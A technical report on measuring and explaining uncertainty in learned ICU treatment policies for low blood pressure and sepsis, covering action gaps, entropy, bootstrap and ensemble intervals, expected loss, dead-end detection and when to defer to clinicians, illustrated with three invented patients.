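# When a learned treatment policy is unsure which action to recommend: finding the ambiguous cases, explaining them and deciding when to defer to clinicians

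## What it means for a treatment policy to be unsure

A learned treatment policy is a rule, fitted to past patient records, that recommends a treatment for each condition a patient may be in. Intensive care suits such rules because staff and monitors record measurements around the clock, while trials have settled few treatment questions. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (Liu, See and colleagues, 2020), a review of 21 studies, reports that only 9% of treatment recommendations in intensive care rest on randomised trials.

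A learned treatment policy normally returns only one treatment. A clinician who reads "give fluids" cannot tell whether fluids came out far ahead of the alternatives or only slightly ahead in an estimate based on a dozen past cases. These situations call for different clinical responses, and much of the difficulty in handling them comes from using the word "ambiguous" for several different things.

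### Low blood pressure as a decision problem

Low blood pressure deprives the organs of blood. Clinicians treat it mainly with fluids, which they run into a vein to fill the circulation, and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. They can give either, both or neither, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) used these four options in *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment*. *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling* (2021) notes that there are guidelines but no standard treatment strategy, because low blood pressure has many underlying causes. A bleeding patient and a patient with a failing heart can have the same blood pressure, but fluid that helps the first may harm the second.

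The methods come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. The patient state is the summary of measurements and history on which the policy bases its recommendation; Zhang and colleagues started from 111 features, including vital signs and past treatments. An action is one of the treatment options. After an action, the patient moves to a new state. The probabilities of the possible next states are roughly what a clinician means by a prognosis. The reward is a number that the designers assign to what happens, for example 100 if the patient survives and −100 if not. A policy maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. Because researchers can't let a computer experiment on critically ill patients, they use *offline* reinforcement learning, which learns only from recorded data.

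The quantity that decides the recommendation is the action value, or Q-value: the estimated long-term outcome of taking an action now and following a given policy afterwards. In symbols,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)]

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a in state s, s′ is the state that comes next, V(s′) is the value of carrying on from there under the policy, and E averages over the states the patient might reach. The discount factor γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count slightly less. With a reward of 1 for survival, 0 for death and no discounting, the action value is simply the probability that the patient survives. (On the scale of 100 and −100, a survival probability of 0.82 becomes a value of 64.)

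Because that definition includes what the policy does "afterwards", the value of giving fluids now includes the effect of a vasopressor that the policy may add four hours later. Two actions can therefore have close values even when the drugs do different things, because a later decision can make up for an earlier one.

The behaviour policy is the pattern of treatment choices that clinicians made in the recorded data. Zhang and colleagues computed it as the share of each action in the historical records, in which clinicians gave no treatment in about 80% of the states. All the evidence a learned policy has about vasopressors comes from the patients to whom clinicians chose to give them.

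### The AI Clinician, and why a policy always has an answer

In the best-known example, *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) built a policy for treating sepsis, a severe infection that causes organs to fail. They cut each patient's record into four-hour steps and grouped the steps into 750 states by similarity across 48 variables. They divided the doses of fluid and of vasopressor into five levels each, which gave 25 actions. They modeled how patients change under treatment by counting how often each action had led from one state to another, then computed the policy with the highest expected reward under that model. On average, the policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the clinicians had given. Using off-policy evaluation, which assesses a policy from existing records, the team estimated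 that patients would have fared better under it.

Jeter and colleagues challenged that estimate by applying the same kind of calculation to a policy of giving no drugs, which often scored above the clinicians. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the calculation then keeps only the patients who received no drugs, and these are the healthiest. They also wrote that the system was a proof of concept, tested only on past records, and "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

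In the last step of its computation, the AI Clinician picks the action with the highest estimated value in each state (the *argmax*). The policy therefore always names an action, and if two values are exactly equal, the software takes one of them. The choice does not depend on how large the lead is over the next action or on how many patients each estimate is based on.

The team guarded against the worst consequence by barring actions that clinicians had almost never taken. In their 2019 reply, they reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the decisions in the training records matched the recommended action. This is partly reassuring, but in the other 237 states, nearly a third, at most 5% matched. The training records covered some 13,700 patients with about 14 time steps each, which comes to roughly 260 decisions per state. At that average, 5% is 13 decisions, and a recommendation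 with 13 precedents looks the same on the screen as one with 200.

Methods have improved since, but most still choose the single action with the highest estimated value. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) trains its policy with conservative Q-learning, which guards against overestimating the value of actions the records do not support. The resulting policy still recommends whichever action has the highest estimated value.

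Much of this research also draws on one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, whose anonymised records make up the public database MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care). Its third version, MIMIC-III, covers 2001 to 2012 and supplied the training data for both the AI Clinician and the study by Zhang and colleagues. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) introduced the successor, which holds measurements, orders, diagnoses, treatments and clinical notes from the same hospital. According to *M3*, a paper on tools for querying MIMIC-IV, version 3.0 held about 364,600 people and 94,500 intensive-care stays. These records still reflect the behaviour policy of a single institution. If its doctors rarely started with a vasopressor in some state, more records from the same hospital will not necessarily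 provide enough examples of that choice. The AI Clinician study tested its policy on records from 128 other hospitals, but trained it on records from this one.

### Three invented patients

The table below gives a policy's estimated survival probabilities for three invented patients with low blood pressure. Each estimate has a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples.

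| Patient (all numbers invented) | Fluids | Vasopressor | Both | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a tie | 0.82 (0.80–0.84) | 0.81 (0.79–0.83) | 0.74 (0.72–0.76) | 0.70 (0.68–0.72) |
| B, thin data | 0.66 (0.60–0.72) | 0.62 (0.40–0.84) | 0.60 (0.48–0.72) | 0.45 (0.38–0.52) |
| C, clear | 0.58 (0.55–0.61) | 0.70 (0.67–0.73) | 0.61 (0.58–0.64) | 0.40 (0.37–0.43) |

An argmax policy recommends fluids for A, fluids for B and a vasopressor for C, without indicating how certain each recommendation is. The action gap, the difference between the highest and second-highest action values, is 0.01 for A, 0.04 for B and 0.09 for C. The intervals suggest that the policy is less sure about B than about A, even though B has the larger gap.

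### A tie, a lack of knowledge, a disagreement

Patient A's two leading options are near-equivalent, meaning their true expected outcomes differ by less than a margin chosen in advance. The choice of margin matters because, at the far ends of A's intervals, fluids could be five percentage points better than a vasopressor or three points worse. A clinical team that treats differences under five points as unimportant can reasonably regard A as a tie, but a team that cares about a single point can't, and would want more data.

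These ties arise partly from the choice of reward. In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020) observe that researchers tend to reward survival because it is a clear goal and easy to measure. They suspect that this choice makes many actions nearly equivalent that would otherwise differ. For example, two doses may keep patients alive equally well while the larger one has severe side effects. Because the reward doesn't count side effects, the two doses get equal values.

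Patient A's case resembles a real dispute. Doctors have argued for years about whether patients in septic shock, the form of sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure, should first get more fluid or an early vasopressor. Peake and Macdonald (2026), who led the ARISE FLUIDS trial of this question, describe its starting point as equipoise, the state in which experts have no good reason to prefer either option. The trial enrolled 1,000 adults at 51 hospitals in Australia, New Zealand and Ireland, according to *Landmark Australasian Study Finds No Survival Benefit from Earlier Vasopressors*, a statement from MRINZ, the institute that managed the trial in New Zealand. *To squeeze or not to squeeze. The ARISE-FLUIDS trial*, from the emergency-medicine site St Emlyn's, quotes the results. Patients in both groups spent a median of 76 of the first 90 days alive and out of hospital, with a difference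 of 0.0 days (95% interval −2.7 to 2.7). However, fluid on the lungs developed in 5.0% of the fluids group and 0.6% of the vasopressor group. A reward based only on days alive and out of hospital would rate the two options as equal, but a patient with weak lungs might prefer the early vasopressor.

Two treatments can tie on average without being equally good for each patient, though. *Fluids in sepsis*, a review, describes the CLOVERS trial, in which 1,563 patients received either restricted or liberal fluids. Similar shares died before going home, 14.0% with restricted fluids and 14.9% with liberal fluids. According to the review, some groups of patients probably still do better with less fluid and others with more, and these differences can cancel out in the average. Patient A's estimates refer to one patient state, which is narrower than a trial population but can still include people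 who need different treatments.

Patient B's case is different. Fluids lead by four points, but the interval for a vasopressor runs from 0.40 to 0.84, so a vasopressor could be far better than fluids or far worse. The estimates rule out only one option, doing nothing. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues, 2025) describes this condition for a choice between treating and not treating: if the interval for a treatment's effect includes both positive and negative values, it is uncertain whether the treatment helps or harms patients of that kind.

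They distinguish two sources of this uncertainty. Statistical uncertainty comes from limited and noisy data, and it shrinks with more patients. It is greatest where overlap fails, meaning that patients in a given state did not receive every action being compared. Causal uncertainty comes from assumptions that no one can check against the data. The main one is that there is no hidden confounding, meaning that no factor missing from the records influenced both the treatment and the outcome. More patients do not reduce this uncertainty. The intervals in the table reflect only statistical uncertainty, so even C is clear only if the causal assumptions hold. If clinicians gave vasopressors mainly to patients who looked stronger to them, and nobody recorded that impression, the 0.70 would be too high but its interval would be just as narrow.

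"Ambiguity" also often refers to disagreement, either among clinicians or among models. Zhang and colleagues look for disagreement among clinicians. They call a state a decision point if at least two actions were each taken for 20 or more very similar patients, and they call large groups of these states decision regions. In *Set-Valued Policy Learning*, Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues (2026) start from disagreement among models, showing that different algorithms trained on the same data can recommend different treatments for the same patient. They trace such conflicts largely to treatments that have statistically indistinguishable outcomes or no effect.

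Disagreement is better understood as a symptom of uncertainty. Fluids and a vasopressor are statistically indistinguishable for both A and B, meaning that an ordinary test would not separate them, and small changes in the training procedure could flip the recommendation. Clinicians may differ out of habit, or because they saw something in the patient that the database lacks. Their disagreement can also make the policy's estimates more reliable. If doctors had split evenly between fluids and vasopressors for patients like C, the records would contain many examples of both, and the comparison would be firmer. Zhang and colleagues argue that records can support a recommendation only in states where clinicians disagree. Where every clinician chose the same treatment, the data don't show what the alternative would have done.

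Agreement among models is also limited evidence that their recommendation is right, because ten models trained on the same confounded records can share an error and recommend the same wrong drug.

In this report, action ambiguity means that a policy's evidence does not single out one action, either because the actions are nearly equivalent or because too little is known. Disagreement about which action to recommend is a reason to check which of these explanations applies.

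### Why the policy's probabilities do not settle it

Many policies attach a probability to each action. Whether 50% fluids and 50% vasopressor means that a policy is unsure depends on how it was built. Behaviour cloning, for example, trains a model to imitate clinicians. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) proposes deriving treatment policies this way because the results are easier to inspect and evaluate. In a cloned policy, 50% for fluids means that about half of the clinicians chose fluids for similar patients, and doesn't show which patients survived.

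Other policies turn action values into probabilities with a formula, most often the softmax, which gives each action a weight proportional to exp(Q/τ). The designer chooses the "temperature" τ, and a lower τ favours the highest-valued action more strongly. With τ = 0.05, the invented values above give fluids a probability of 47% for A and 57% for B. With τ = 0.01, the same values give 73% and 98%. The choice for B now looks almost certain, although no patients were added to the data and the runner-up treatment might be much better. The formula does not use the widths of the intervals, so B's probabilities would be the same if each value had been estimated from ten thousand patients.

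An argmax policy is the extreme case, with 100% on one action for all three patients.

To tell A from B, one needs to know both how far apart the estimates are and how precise each one is. If a hospital treats A as a case of missing knowledge, a doctor spends time on a second opinion or another test that is unlikely to change the survival estimate, instead of considering whether this patient's lungs or kidneys tolerate fluid well. If it treats B as a tie, the doctor is told that fluids and a vasopressor are equally good and picks whichever is at hand, although one of them may be more than twenty points worse.

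Patient A's treatment needs to be chosen by preference. A set-valued policy, which returns several acceptable actions, could list the options side by side. Patient B's case needs more knowledge, which could come from further records of similar patients, a missing measurement, or a clinician's judgement. Deferral means that the system leaves the decision to the clinician. Patient C needs neither a choice by preference nor more knowledge, as long as the records left out nothing that mattered.

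## Measuring how close the options are in a given patient state

A fitted policy assigns an action value to each option, and the simplest ambiguity scores use only those values. Scores that also use the precision of each value can distinguish between patients who have the same action values estimated with different precision, but they take more computation.

### Scores that use only the values

The action gap is one subtraction:

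gap(s) = Q(s, a₁) − Q(s, a₂)

where a₁ is the leading action in state s and a₂ the runner-up. A hospital that flagged patients by smallest gap would reach A (0.01) before B (0.04), although the evidence about B is much weaker.

The gap also depends on the reward scale. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) multiplies rewards of 100 for survival and −100 for death by 0.01. This turns a gap of 2 into 0.02 without changing any patient's prospects. A threshold from one study therefore has to be converted to another study's reward scale before it can be used there.

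Dividing the gap by the size of the best value seems to solve this:

relative gap(s) = (Q(s, a₁) − Q(s, a₂)) / |Q(s, a₁)|

This gives about 1% for A, 6% for B and 13% for C. Multiplying all rewards by a constant no longer changes the relative gap, but adding a constant to them still does. On the scale of 100 and −100, A's leading values become 64 and 62, and the relative gap rises from 1% to 3%. The distortion is worst when the chance of survival is near 50%. If a patient's two best options had survival probabilities of 0.51 and 0.50, the values would be 2 and 0, and the relative gap would be 100%. Where survival is the only reward, it is safer to convert the values back to survival probabilities and measure the gap in percentage points.

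Entropy takes in all the options at once. It measures how evenly a policy spreads its probabilities π(a|s) over the actions:

H(s) = −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s)

Entropy, measured in nats, is zero if one action has all the probability and 1.39 if four actions share it equally. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of options. For the same action values, patient A's entropy is 0.58 nats (about 1.8 effective options) with a softmax temperature of 0.01 and 1.28 nats (about 3.6 effective options) with a temperature of 0.1. Patient B's entropy is 0.11 nats at the lower temperature and 1.22 nats at the higher one, so the choice of action looks more settled for B than for A at both temperatures.

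Designers often choose the temperature for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. Pei and colleagues, for example, set the temperature of one comparison policy so that its average entropy matched that of the clinicians' choices. In *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, Wanjari (2026) treats low entropy as confidence. Wanjari trained two policies on the same MIMIC-III sepsis data, one with a penalty on actions far from the recorded cases. Entropy was 0.83 nats without the penalty and 0.69 with it. The penalized policy concentrates more on particular actions, but it had no additional patient data to support doing so.

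### Where the intervals come from

There are three common ways to estimate how precise an action value is.

The bootstrap imitates the collection of a new dataset. An analyst draws patients at random from the records, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. The analyst then refits all the action values on the resampled data and repeats this perhaps 100 times. The middle 95% of the refitted values for an action form its interval. The analyst draws whole patients rather than single time steps because all the steps of one patient lead to the same outcome, and treating them as independent evidence would make the intervals too narrow.

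Refitting a large neural network 100 times takes a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for methods that need less. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) keeps ten tables of action values alongside a main one. Each of the ten is updated on each step in the data with a probability of one half, and the variance across them measures uncertainty. However, all ten updates use the main table's estimate of the patient's later prospects, so the variance leaves out much of the uncertainty about what happens after the next step.

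An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task, often on the same data but from different random starting points. *Treatment Response Optimized Clinical Decision Support AI System via Digital Twin Simulation* (2026) uses five networks. It takes their mean μ(s, a) as the action value and their standard deviation as the uncertainty:

σ(s, a) = √[ Σₖ (Qₖ(s, a) − μ(s, a))² / (H − 1) ]

where Qₖ is the k-th network's estimate and H is the number of networks, here five. If the networks differ only in their random starts, σ reflects the training procedure and says little about what another sample of patients would have changed. Five networks also pin down σ poorly. For normally distributed values, the true spread could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the computed one.

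A Bayesian analysis produces a posterior, a probability distribution for the action value given the data and a prior belief. In the simplest case, the value is the share of similar patients who survived. The width of Patient B's interval for a vasopressor would then correspond to about 19 patients, and the width for fluids to about 240. Suppose that 12 of the 19 survived, and that the analyst beforehand considered every survival probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. Then 95% of the posterior probability lies between about 0.4 and 0.8. For a sequence of decisions, the exact calculation is usually too hard. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes approximating it with bootstrapped networks, whose values are similar where data are rich and diverse where data are scarce.

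### Scores that use the intervals

With K refitted models, the most direct score is the share that agree with the recommendation:

agreement(s) = (number of models whose best action is a₁) / K

If the errors in the invented table are normal and independent, about 76% of refits would recommend fluids for A and 24% a vasopressor. For B, about 53% would recommend fluids, 34% a vasopressor and 13% both. Agreement is correctly lower for B than for A, but it is a coarse measure when there are few models. Five refits would unanimously recommend fluids for A about one time in four, making a tie look settled. A vote also ignores margins, so a refit in which a vasopressor leads by 0.001 counts as much as one in which it leads by 0.2.

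The probability that the leading action is truly better than the runner-up follows from the same intervals. If Δ is the gap and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard errors of the two values, then

P(a₁ better than a₂) = Φ(Δ / σ_Δ), with σ_Δ = √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so A's two standard errors are both 0.02 / 1.96, or about 0.010. Combined, they give 0.0144. The gap of 0.01 is 0.69 times that, and the probability is 0.76. For B, standard errors of 0.031 and 0.112 combine to 0.116. The gap of 0.04 is only 0.34 times that, and the probability is 0.63. Reading these numbers as probabilities assumes that the values are unbiased and that nobody had reason to favour one drug beforehand.

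Independence is a strong assumption too. The values of fluids and a vasopressor both depend on estimates of how the patient fares afterwards, and an error in those estimates can raise or lower both values together. If the errors in A's two values had a correlation of 0.8, the probability that fluids are better would be 0.94 instead of 0.76. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids assuming independence by treating an ensemble as a joint distribution over all the action values in a state. An analyst can subtract one action's value from the other's within each refit and look at the spread of the differences, which can't be recovered from two separate intervals.

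Even a correct probability leaves out the size of the possible mistake. At 0.76 and 0.63, A and B both look like cases of mild preference, but an error about B could cost far more. The expected loss adds this:

loss(s) = E[ maxₐ Q(s, a) − Q(s, a₁) ]

where E averages over the plausible values of all the actions. With refitted models, one takes the best value in each refit, subtracts the value of the recommended action in that refit and averages the results. For two options with normal errors, the formula is

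loss = σ_Δ · φ(Δ/σ_Δ) − Δ · Φ(−Δ/σ_Δ)

where φ is the normal density. Choosing fluids over a vasopressor has an expected loss of about 0.002 for A and 0.029 for B. In other words, always giving fluids would cost about 2 lives per 1,000 patients like A, and about 29 per 1,000 patients like B, compared with knowing which of the two drugs was truly better. If the comparison includes all four options, B's loss rises to about 0.034. Decision analysts call this quantity the expected value of perfect information, and it puts an upper limit on what a second opinion or another test could gain, as far as survival goes.

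| Score (all patients invented) | A, a tie | B, thin data | C, clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action gap | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Gap relative to best value | 1% | 6% | 13% |
| Entropy, temperature 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Entropy, temperature 0.1 | 1.28 | 1.22 | 1.06 |
| Refits that agree with the recommendation | 76% | 53% | almost 100% |
| Probability of beating the runner-up | 0.76 | 0.63 | over 0.99 |
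| Expected loss against the runner-up | 0.002 | 0.029 | almost 0 |

Distinguishing all three kinds of patient takes more than one row. Expected loss separates B from the other two but is similar for A and C, which differ in their gaps. A has a small gap and a small loss, as expected in a tie, while C has a large gap and almost no loss.

An analyst can also test for a tie directly by computing the probability that the true difference lies within the margin chosen in advance. With a margin of five percentage points, that probability is over 99% for A and about 31% for B.

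### What distorts the scores

When several treatments are equally good, the highest estimate is probably too high, because taking the maximum favours upward errors. If fluids and a vasopressor were exactly equal for patient A, with standard errors of 0.010, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.012, slightly more than the 0.01 in the table. For patient B, the average gap from chance alone would be 0.09, more than twice the gap in the table. This bias grows with the number of actions. Among 25 equally good actions with independent errors of the same size, the highest estimate is on average about two standard errors above the true value.

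In sequential problems, the inflated maximum then feeds into the estimated values of earlier states. A system that can try out its recommendations eventually corrects this error from the outcomes, but a system trained offline gets no such feedback, so the error remains.

Offline methods such as conservative Q-learning therefore build in pessimism by lowering the values of poorly supported actions. This makes the policy safer but can make the action gap a misleading measure of ambiguity. Suppose such a method lowers B's value for a vasopressor from 0.62 to 0.50 and the value for both treatments from 0.60 to 0.55, because clinicians seldom chose either. Fluids now lead by 0.11, a larger gap than C's, so the least-known case looks like the clearest. Models trained with the same penalty will tend to agree on this, so high agreement between them doesn't rule out the problem. Measuring ambiguity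 in a pessimistic policy requires a second set of values calculated without the penalty, or at least the number of patients each value is based on.

Models in an ensemble can also share a bias from confounded records. If patient C's true value for a vasopressor were 0.60 instead of 0.70, giving both treatments would be slightly better, but nearly every refit would still recommend a vasopressor, and the probability and the expected loss would stay the same. Gutman and colleagues propose intervals that cover statistical and causal uncertainty jointly. The user has to set a limit on how strongly unrecorded factors may have influenced the choice of treatment, because that limit cannot be estimated from the data.

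### Two early sepsis studies

In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) applied the bootstrap to 21,189 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, which contained 335,703 transitions between four-hour steps. They grouped the patients' conditions into 200 states and combined five levels of fluid with six levels of vasopressor into 30 actions. The reward was 1 for discharge and −1 for death. Because this model has only 6,000 action values, it takes a few minutes to fit, and they could refit it on 100 resampled sets of patients. They note that studies with deep networks sometimes use only five.

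For each state, the method sorts the actions into three groups. It accepts the action with the highest value and every action whose value is not significantly lower, rejects those whose value is significantly lower, and marks as unobserved those that clinicians never took in that state. A clinician sees a range of doses instead of a single one, and the range tends to widen where the highest value is uncertain. The sets of Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues also grow with uncertainty. The method rejected 69.9% of the actions that clinicians had taken, with a stated confidence of 99%. When the team added a reward for short-term improvement in the predicted risk of death, the share fell to 64.0%.

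These figures probably overstate how often the data show a clinician to be wrong. The team compared actions with a rank-sum test, which checks whether the numbers in one group tend to be higher than those in another. Their description suggests that they ran it on the 100 refitted values of each action. If so, the test shows only that the two sets of refits differ on average, which is a much weaker finding than a difference between the treatments. For patient A, the test would almost certainly reject a vasopressor, even though a quarter of the refits favour it. Running more refits would make the result more significant without adding any patients. The share of refits in which one action beats the other does not have this problem.

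Liu and colleagues also note that the bootstrap cannot detect bias in the training data. If a state mixes sicker and healthier patients, the healthier ones receive less treatment and survive more often, so the policy learns to treat less. Liu and colleagues reduced this effect by grouping patients according to the features most closely related to treatment and outcome, but some mixing remained. In their comparison, the estimated value of what clinicians did was not significantly different from that of giving every patient no vasopressors and minimal fluid. This seems unlikely to be true of real patients with sepsis, and narrow intervals around such values give little reason to trust them.

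Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning*, used neural networks and shorter time steps. Their policy chooses among nine combinations of fluid and vasopressor every hour. The reward is 15 for survival and −15 for death, with small intermediate rewards for changes in organ function. The cohort had 18,472 patients, of whom 1,828 died, according to the study's preprint (Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues, 2021).

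Their networks estimate a whole distribution of possible outcomes for each action, where most methods estimate only an average. This lets them separate model uncertainty from environment uncertainty, which a single interval can blur. Model uncertainty is the disagreement between networks trained on 25 resampled datasets, which they measure by how far each network's distribution lies from the average one (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). Environment uncertainty is the spread of the outcome distribution, measured by its entropy. A patient whose survival probability is known from thousands of cases to be 0.5 would have high environment uncertainty and hardly any model uncertainty. Only model uncertainty makes it unclear which treatment is better. The entropy of the outcome distribution describes what may happen to the patient, whereas the entropy of a policy's probabilities describes how the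 policy spreads its recommendations.

As patients approached death, model uncertainty rose and the entropy of the outcomes fell sharply. The team attributes the rise to the rarity of these states and the many ways a patient with sepsis can deteriorate. Entropy fell because death had become likely whatever treatment patients received. Among validation patients, average model uncertainty about giving no treatment was 0.36 for those who died and 0.09 for survivors, according to the preprint.

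Action values were close together in healthier patients, for whom the policy can make up for a poor choice an hour later. A hospital that ranked patients only by the gap between action values would fill its list of doubtful cases with people who are doing well. Patients near death often had larger gaps but less reliable values.

To choose an action, Nanayakkara and colleagues combine the ingredients in one preference score:

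preference(s, a) = β · softmax(Q(s, a)) + (1 − β) · G(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Here G is the estimated probability that a clinician would choose the action, u is the model uncertainty, and the user sets the weights β and λ. Favouring familiar treatments this way is reasonable, but the combined score no longer shows why an action ranked low. A vasopressor for patient B could rank low because its estimated value was low, because clinicians seldom gave it or because that estimate was uncertain.

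### How later methods use uncertainty

Liu and colleagues mainly displayed uncertainty to the clinician, but in work from 2025 and 2026 it more often determines what the system does. *Treatment Response Optimized Clinical Decision Support AI System via Digital Twin Simulation* sends cases with high ensemble uncertainty to clinicians, who supply a treatment label. *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reports that, in tests on synthetic patients, a similar trigger using five networks reduced the experts' workload without loss of safety.

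Pei and colleagues use disagreement between two value estimates to filter treatments. A language model trained on clinicians' choices proposes eight candidates from 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. A separate value model scores each candidate twice, using two output layers ("heads") that started from different random weights. The system sets aside candidates whose two scores differ too much and picks the highest-valued of the rest. If every candidate fails the filter, the system chooses from all eight, so it always makes a recommendation.

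The paper states that this disagreement is not calibrated uncertainty, and its method explains why. The method averages three trained copies of the value model before comparing the heads, which removes much of the disagreement between copies. The cutoff is the 75th percentile of disagreement on recorded decisions, so a quarter of those decisions exceed it however precise or poor the value estimates are. The filter can rank candidates by reliability, but it cannot give the probability that one treatment is better than another.

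*Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (Kumar, Saran and colleagues, 2026) uses several models in nearly the opposite way. Its system chooses among the same four options as for the invented patients. Two models estimate the probability of each treatment, and if either gives fluids or a vasopressor a probability above a threshold, the system recommends the more probable of those two treatments. Otherwise, it follows the reinforcement-learning policy. The paper describes the rule as conservative, but it lets one confident model overrule the others, so the clinician can receive a firm recommendation even when the models disagree.

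*UNIQ* (2026), a general method for offline reinforcement learning, rescales an ensemble's spread because its scale differs from task to task. A standard deviation of 0.05 may correspond to large errors in one problem and small ones in another. The rescaling uses conformal calibration, a technique that matches stated uncertainty to actual errors on held-out data. In medicine, this calibration is limited because held-out records show only what followed the treatment a patient received. They can check the values of common treatments much better than the value of the vasopressor that patients like B hardly ever got.

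## Finding out why the policy is unsure

Scores such as the action gap and the expected loss show that a recommendation is weak, but different causes can produce the same scores and call for different responses. From the existing estimates and patient counts, an analyst can quickly check whether the treatments are equally good, whether any treatment changes the outcome, and whether enough patients received each option. It takes longer to check for hidden confounding, a patient state that is too coarse, an incomplete reward or dependence on the learning method, because these checks require outside knowledge or a refitted policy.

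### Treatments that work equally well

Many drugs have a range of doses over which the effect on survival barely changes. Two doses in that range will have close action values however many patients the analyst adds. To test for such a tie, the analyst calculates the probability that the true difference in value lies within the chosen margin. For patient A, this probability is over 99%. The tie is still provisional until the later checks are done, because a coarse state, an incomplete reward or hidden confounding can also make the probability high when one dose is actually better.

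Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, looked for the effects of treatment in hourly records of 33,779 patients with sepsis. They trained 81 neural networks to predict how a patient's severity scores would change over the next 6, 12 or 18 hours. Some networks were trained on the actual doses of fluid and vasopressor during that time, and others on the same average dose for every patient. Both groups had almost the same prediction errors. Replacing the real doses with zeros or with other patients' doses at test time also changed the errors little. They stayed within 0.05 standard deviations of each other for two severity scores and within 0.1 for the third.

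Separate models predicted the doses poorly, so doctors did vary the dose among similar patients. This rules out the explanation that doctors treat similar patients identically, which would mean the dose adds nothing to what the state already shows. Park and colleagues conclude that the variation was too small to cause measurable differences in outcome, perhaps because a range of doses has similar effects. They also accept that their models may have failed to use the treatment information.

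Confounding is another possible explanation. If doctors raise the dose when a patient is getting worse, a drug that slows the decline may be followed by only average outcomes and so look useless. A policy trained on such records would have small action gaps whether or not the drug works. A randomised trial such as ARISE FLUIDS is better evidence of a tie because patients are assigned to treatments at random.

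### Patients whom no treatment helps

Action values are also close when the outcome will be the same whatever clinicians do. Nanayakkara and colleagues saw this in healthier patients, who recover under most treatments. It also happens in dead-ends, which *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-Risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) defines as states from which a patient will die whatever treatment follows. A policy still ranks the options in such a state. In an invented example where the survival probability is 0.03 with fluids and 0.02 with a vasopressor, the absolute gap is only 0.01, but the relative gap is 33%, far above patient C's 13%.

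To find dead-ends, Fatemi and colleagues train two networks with different rewards. One network receives −1 for a death and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. Its value for a treatment, Q_D(s, a), is minus the probability that the patient dies even if every later decision is the best available. The other network receives 1 for a recovery, so its value is the best achievable chance of recovering. In a dead-end, the first value is close to −1 and the second is close to 0 for every treatment. Requiring both conditions guards against an error in either network.

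The same values limit how often a policy may choose a treatment that leads towards a dead-end:

π(a|s) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

If a treatment leaves the patient with at least an 80% chance of dying, Q_D is −0.8 and the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time. The aim is to avoid bad treatments, which takes less evidence than finding the best one. Fatemi and colleagues found dead-ends among patients with sepsis in MIMIC-III, and clinicians had given some treatments that broke this limit.

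In a follow-up, *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023) estimate the whole distribution of outcomes for a treatment and judge it by the worst part of that distribution, with the user choosing how large that part is. They report warnings 10 hours earlier on average and a 20% increase in detection. A more cautious setting will also flag more patients who would have recovered, so an early warning does not prove that treatment has become useless.

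If every action value is near zero, the analyst should look for survivors among similar patients and check whether doctors had withdrawn treatment. When doctors stop treating patients they consider beyond help, the records contain no survivors, and the state looks like a dead end even if continued treatment would have saved some of them. For a patient who really is in a dead end, the useful conversation is about comfort and the family's wishes. The analyst can learn more from earlier states, where the treatments still led to different outcomes. If all values are near one, including the value of doing nothing, the least burdensome option is usually sensible.

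### Too few patients on one option

*Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* (Jesson, Mindermann and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two shortages of data. Similarity is insufficient when the records contain hardly anyone like the patient. Overlap is insufficient when the records contain similar patients but nearly all of them received the same treatment. Counting the similar patients who received each treatment shows which shortage applies. Patient B's intervals correspond to about 240 similar patients who received fluids and 19 who received a vasopressor, so the problem is overlap. Records from hospitals where doctors use vasopressors more readily would help. If the problem were similarity, the policy would need records from hospitals that see more patients like B.

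A large dataset can still have this problem. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied 44,894 patients from a Korean stroke registry who left hospital on one of six combinations of drugs against blood clots, with or without a statin. Of these patients, 58.9% received two antiplatelet drugs, but only 1.7%, about 760 people, received a single antiplatelet drug without a statin. When Rhee reweighted the records to match a learned policy's choices, they carried only as much information as 0.21% of the original sample.

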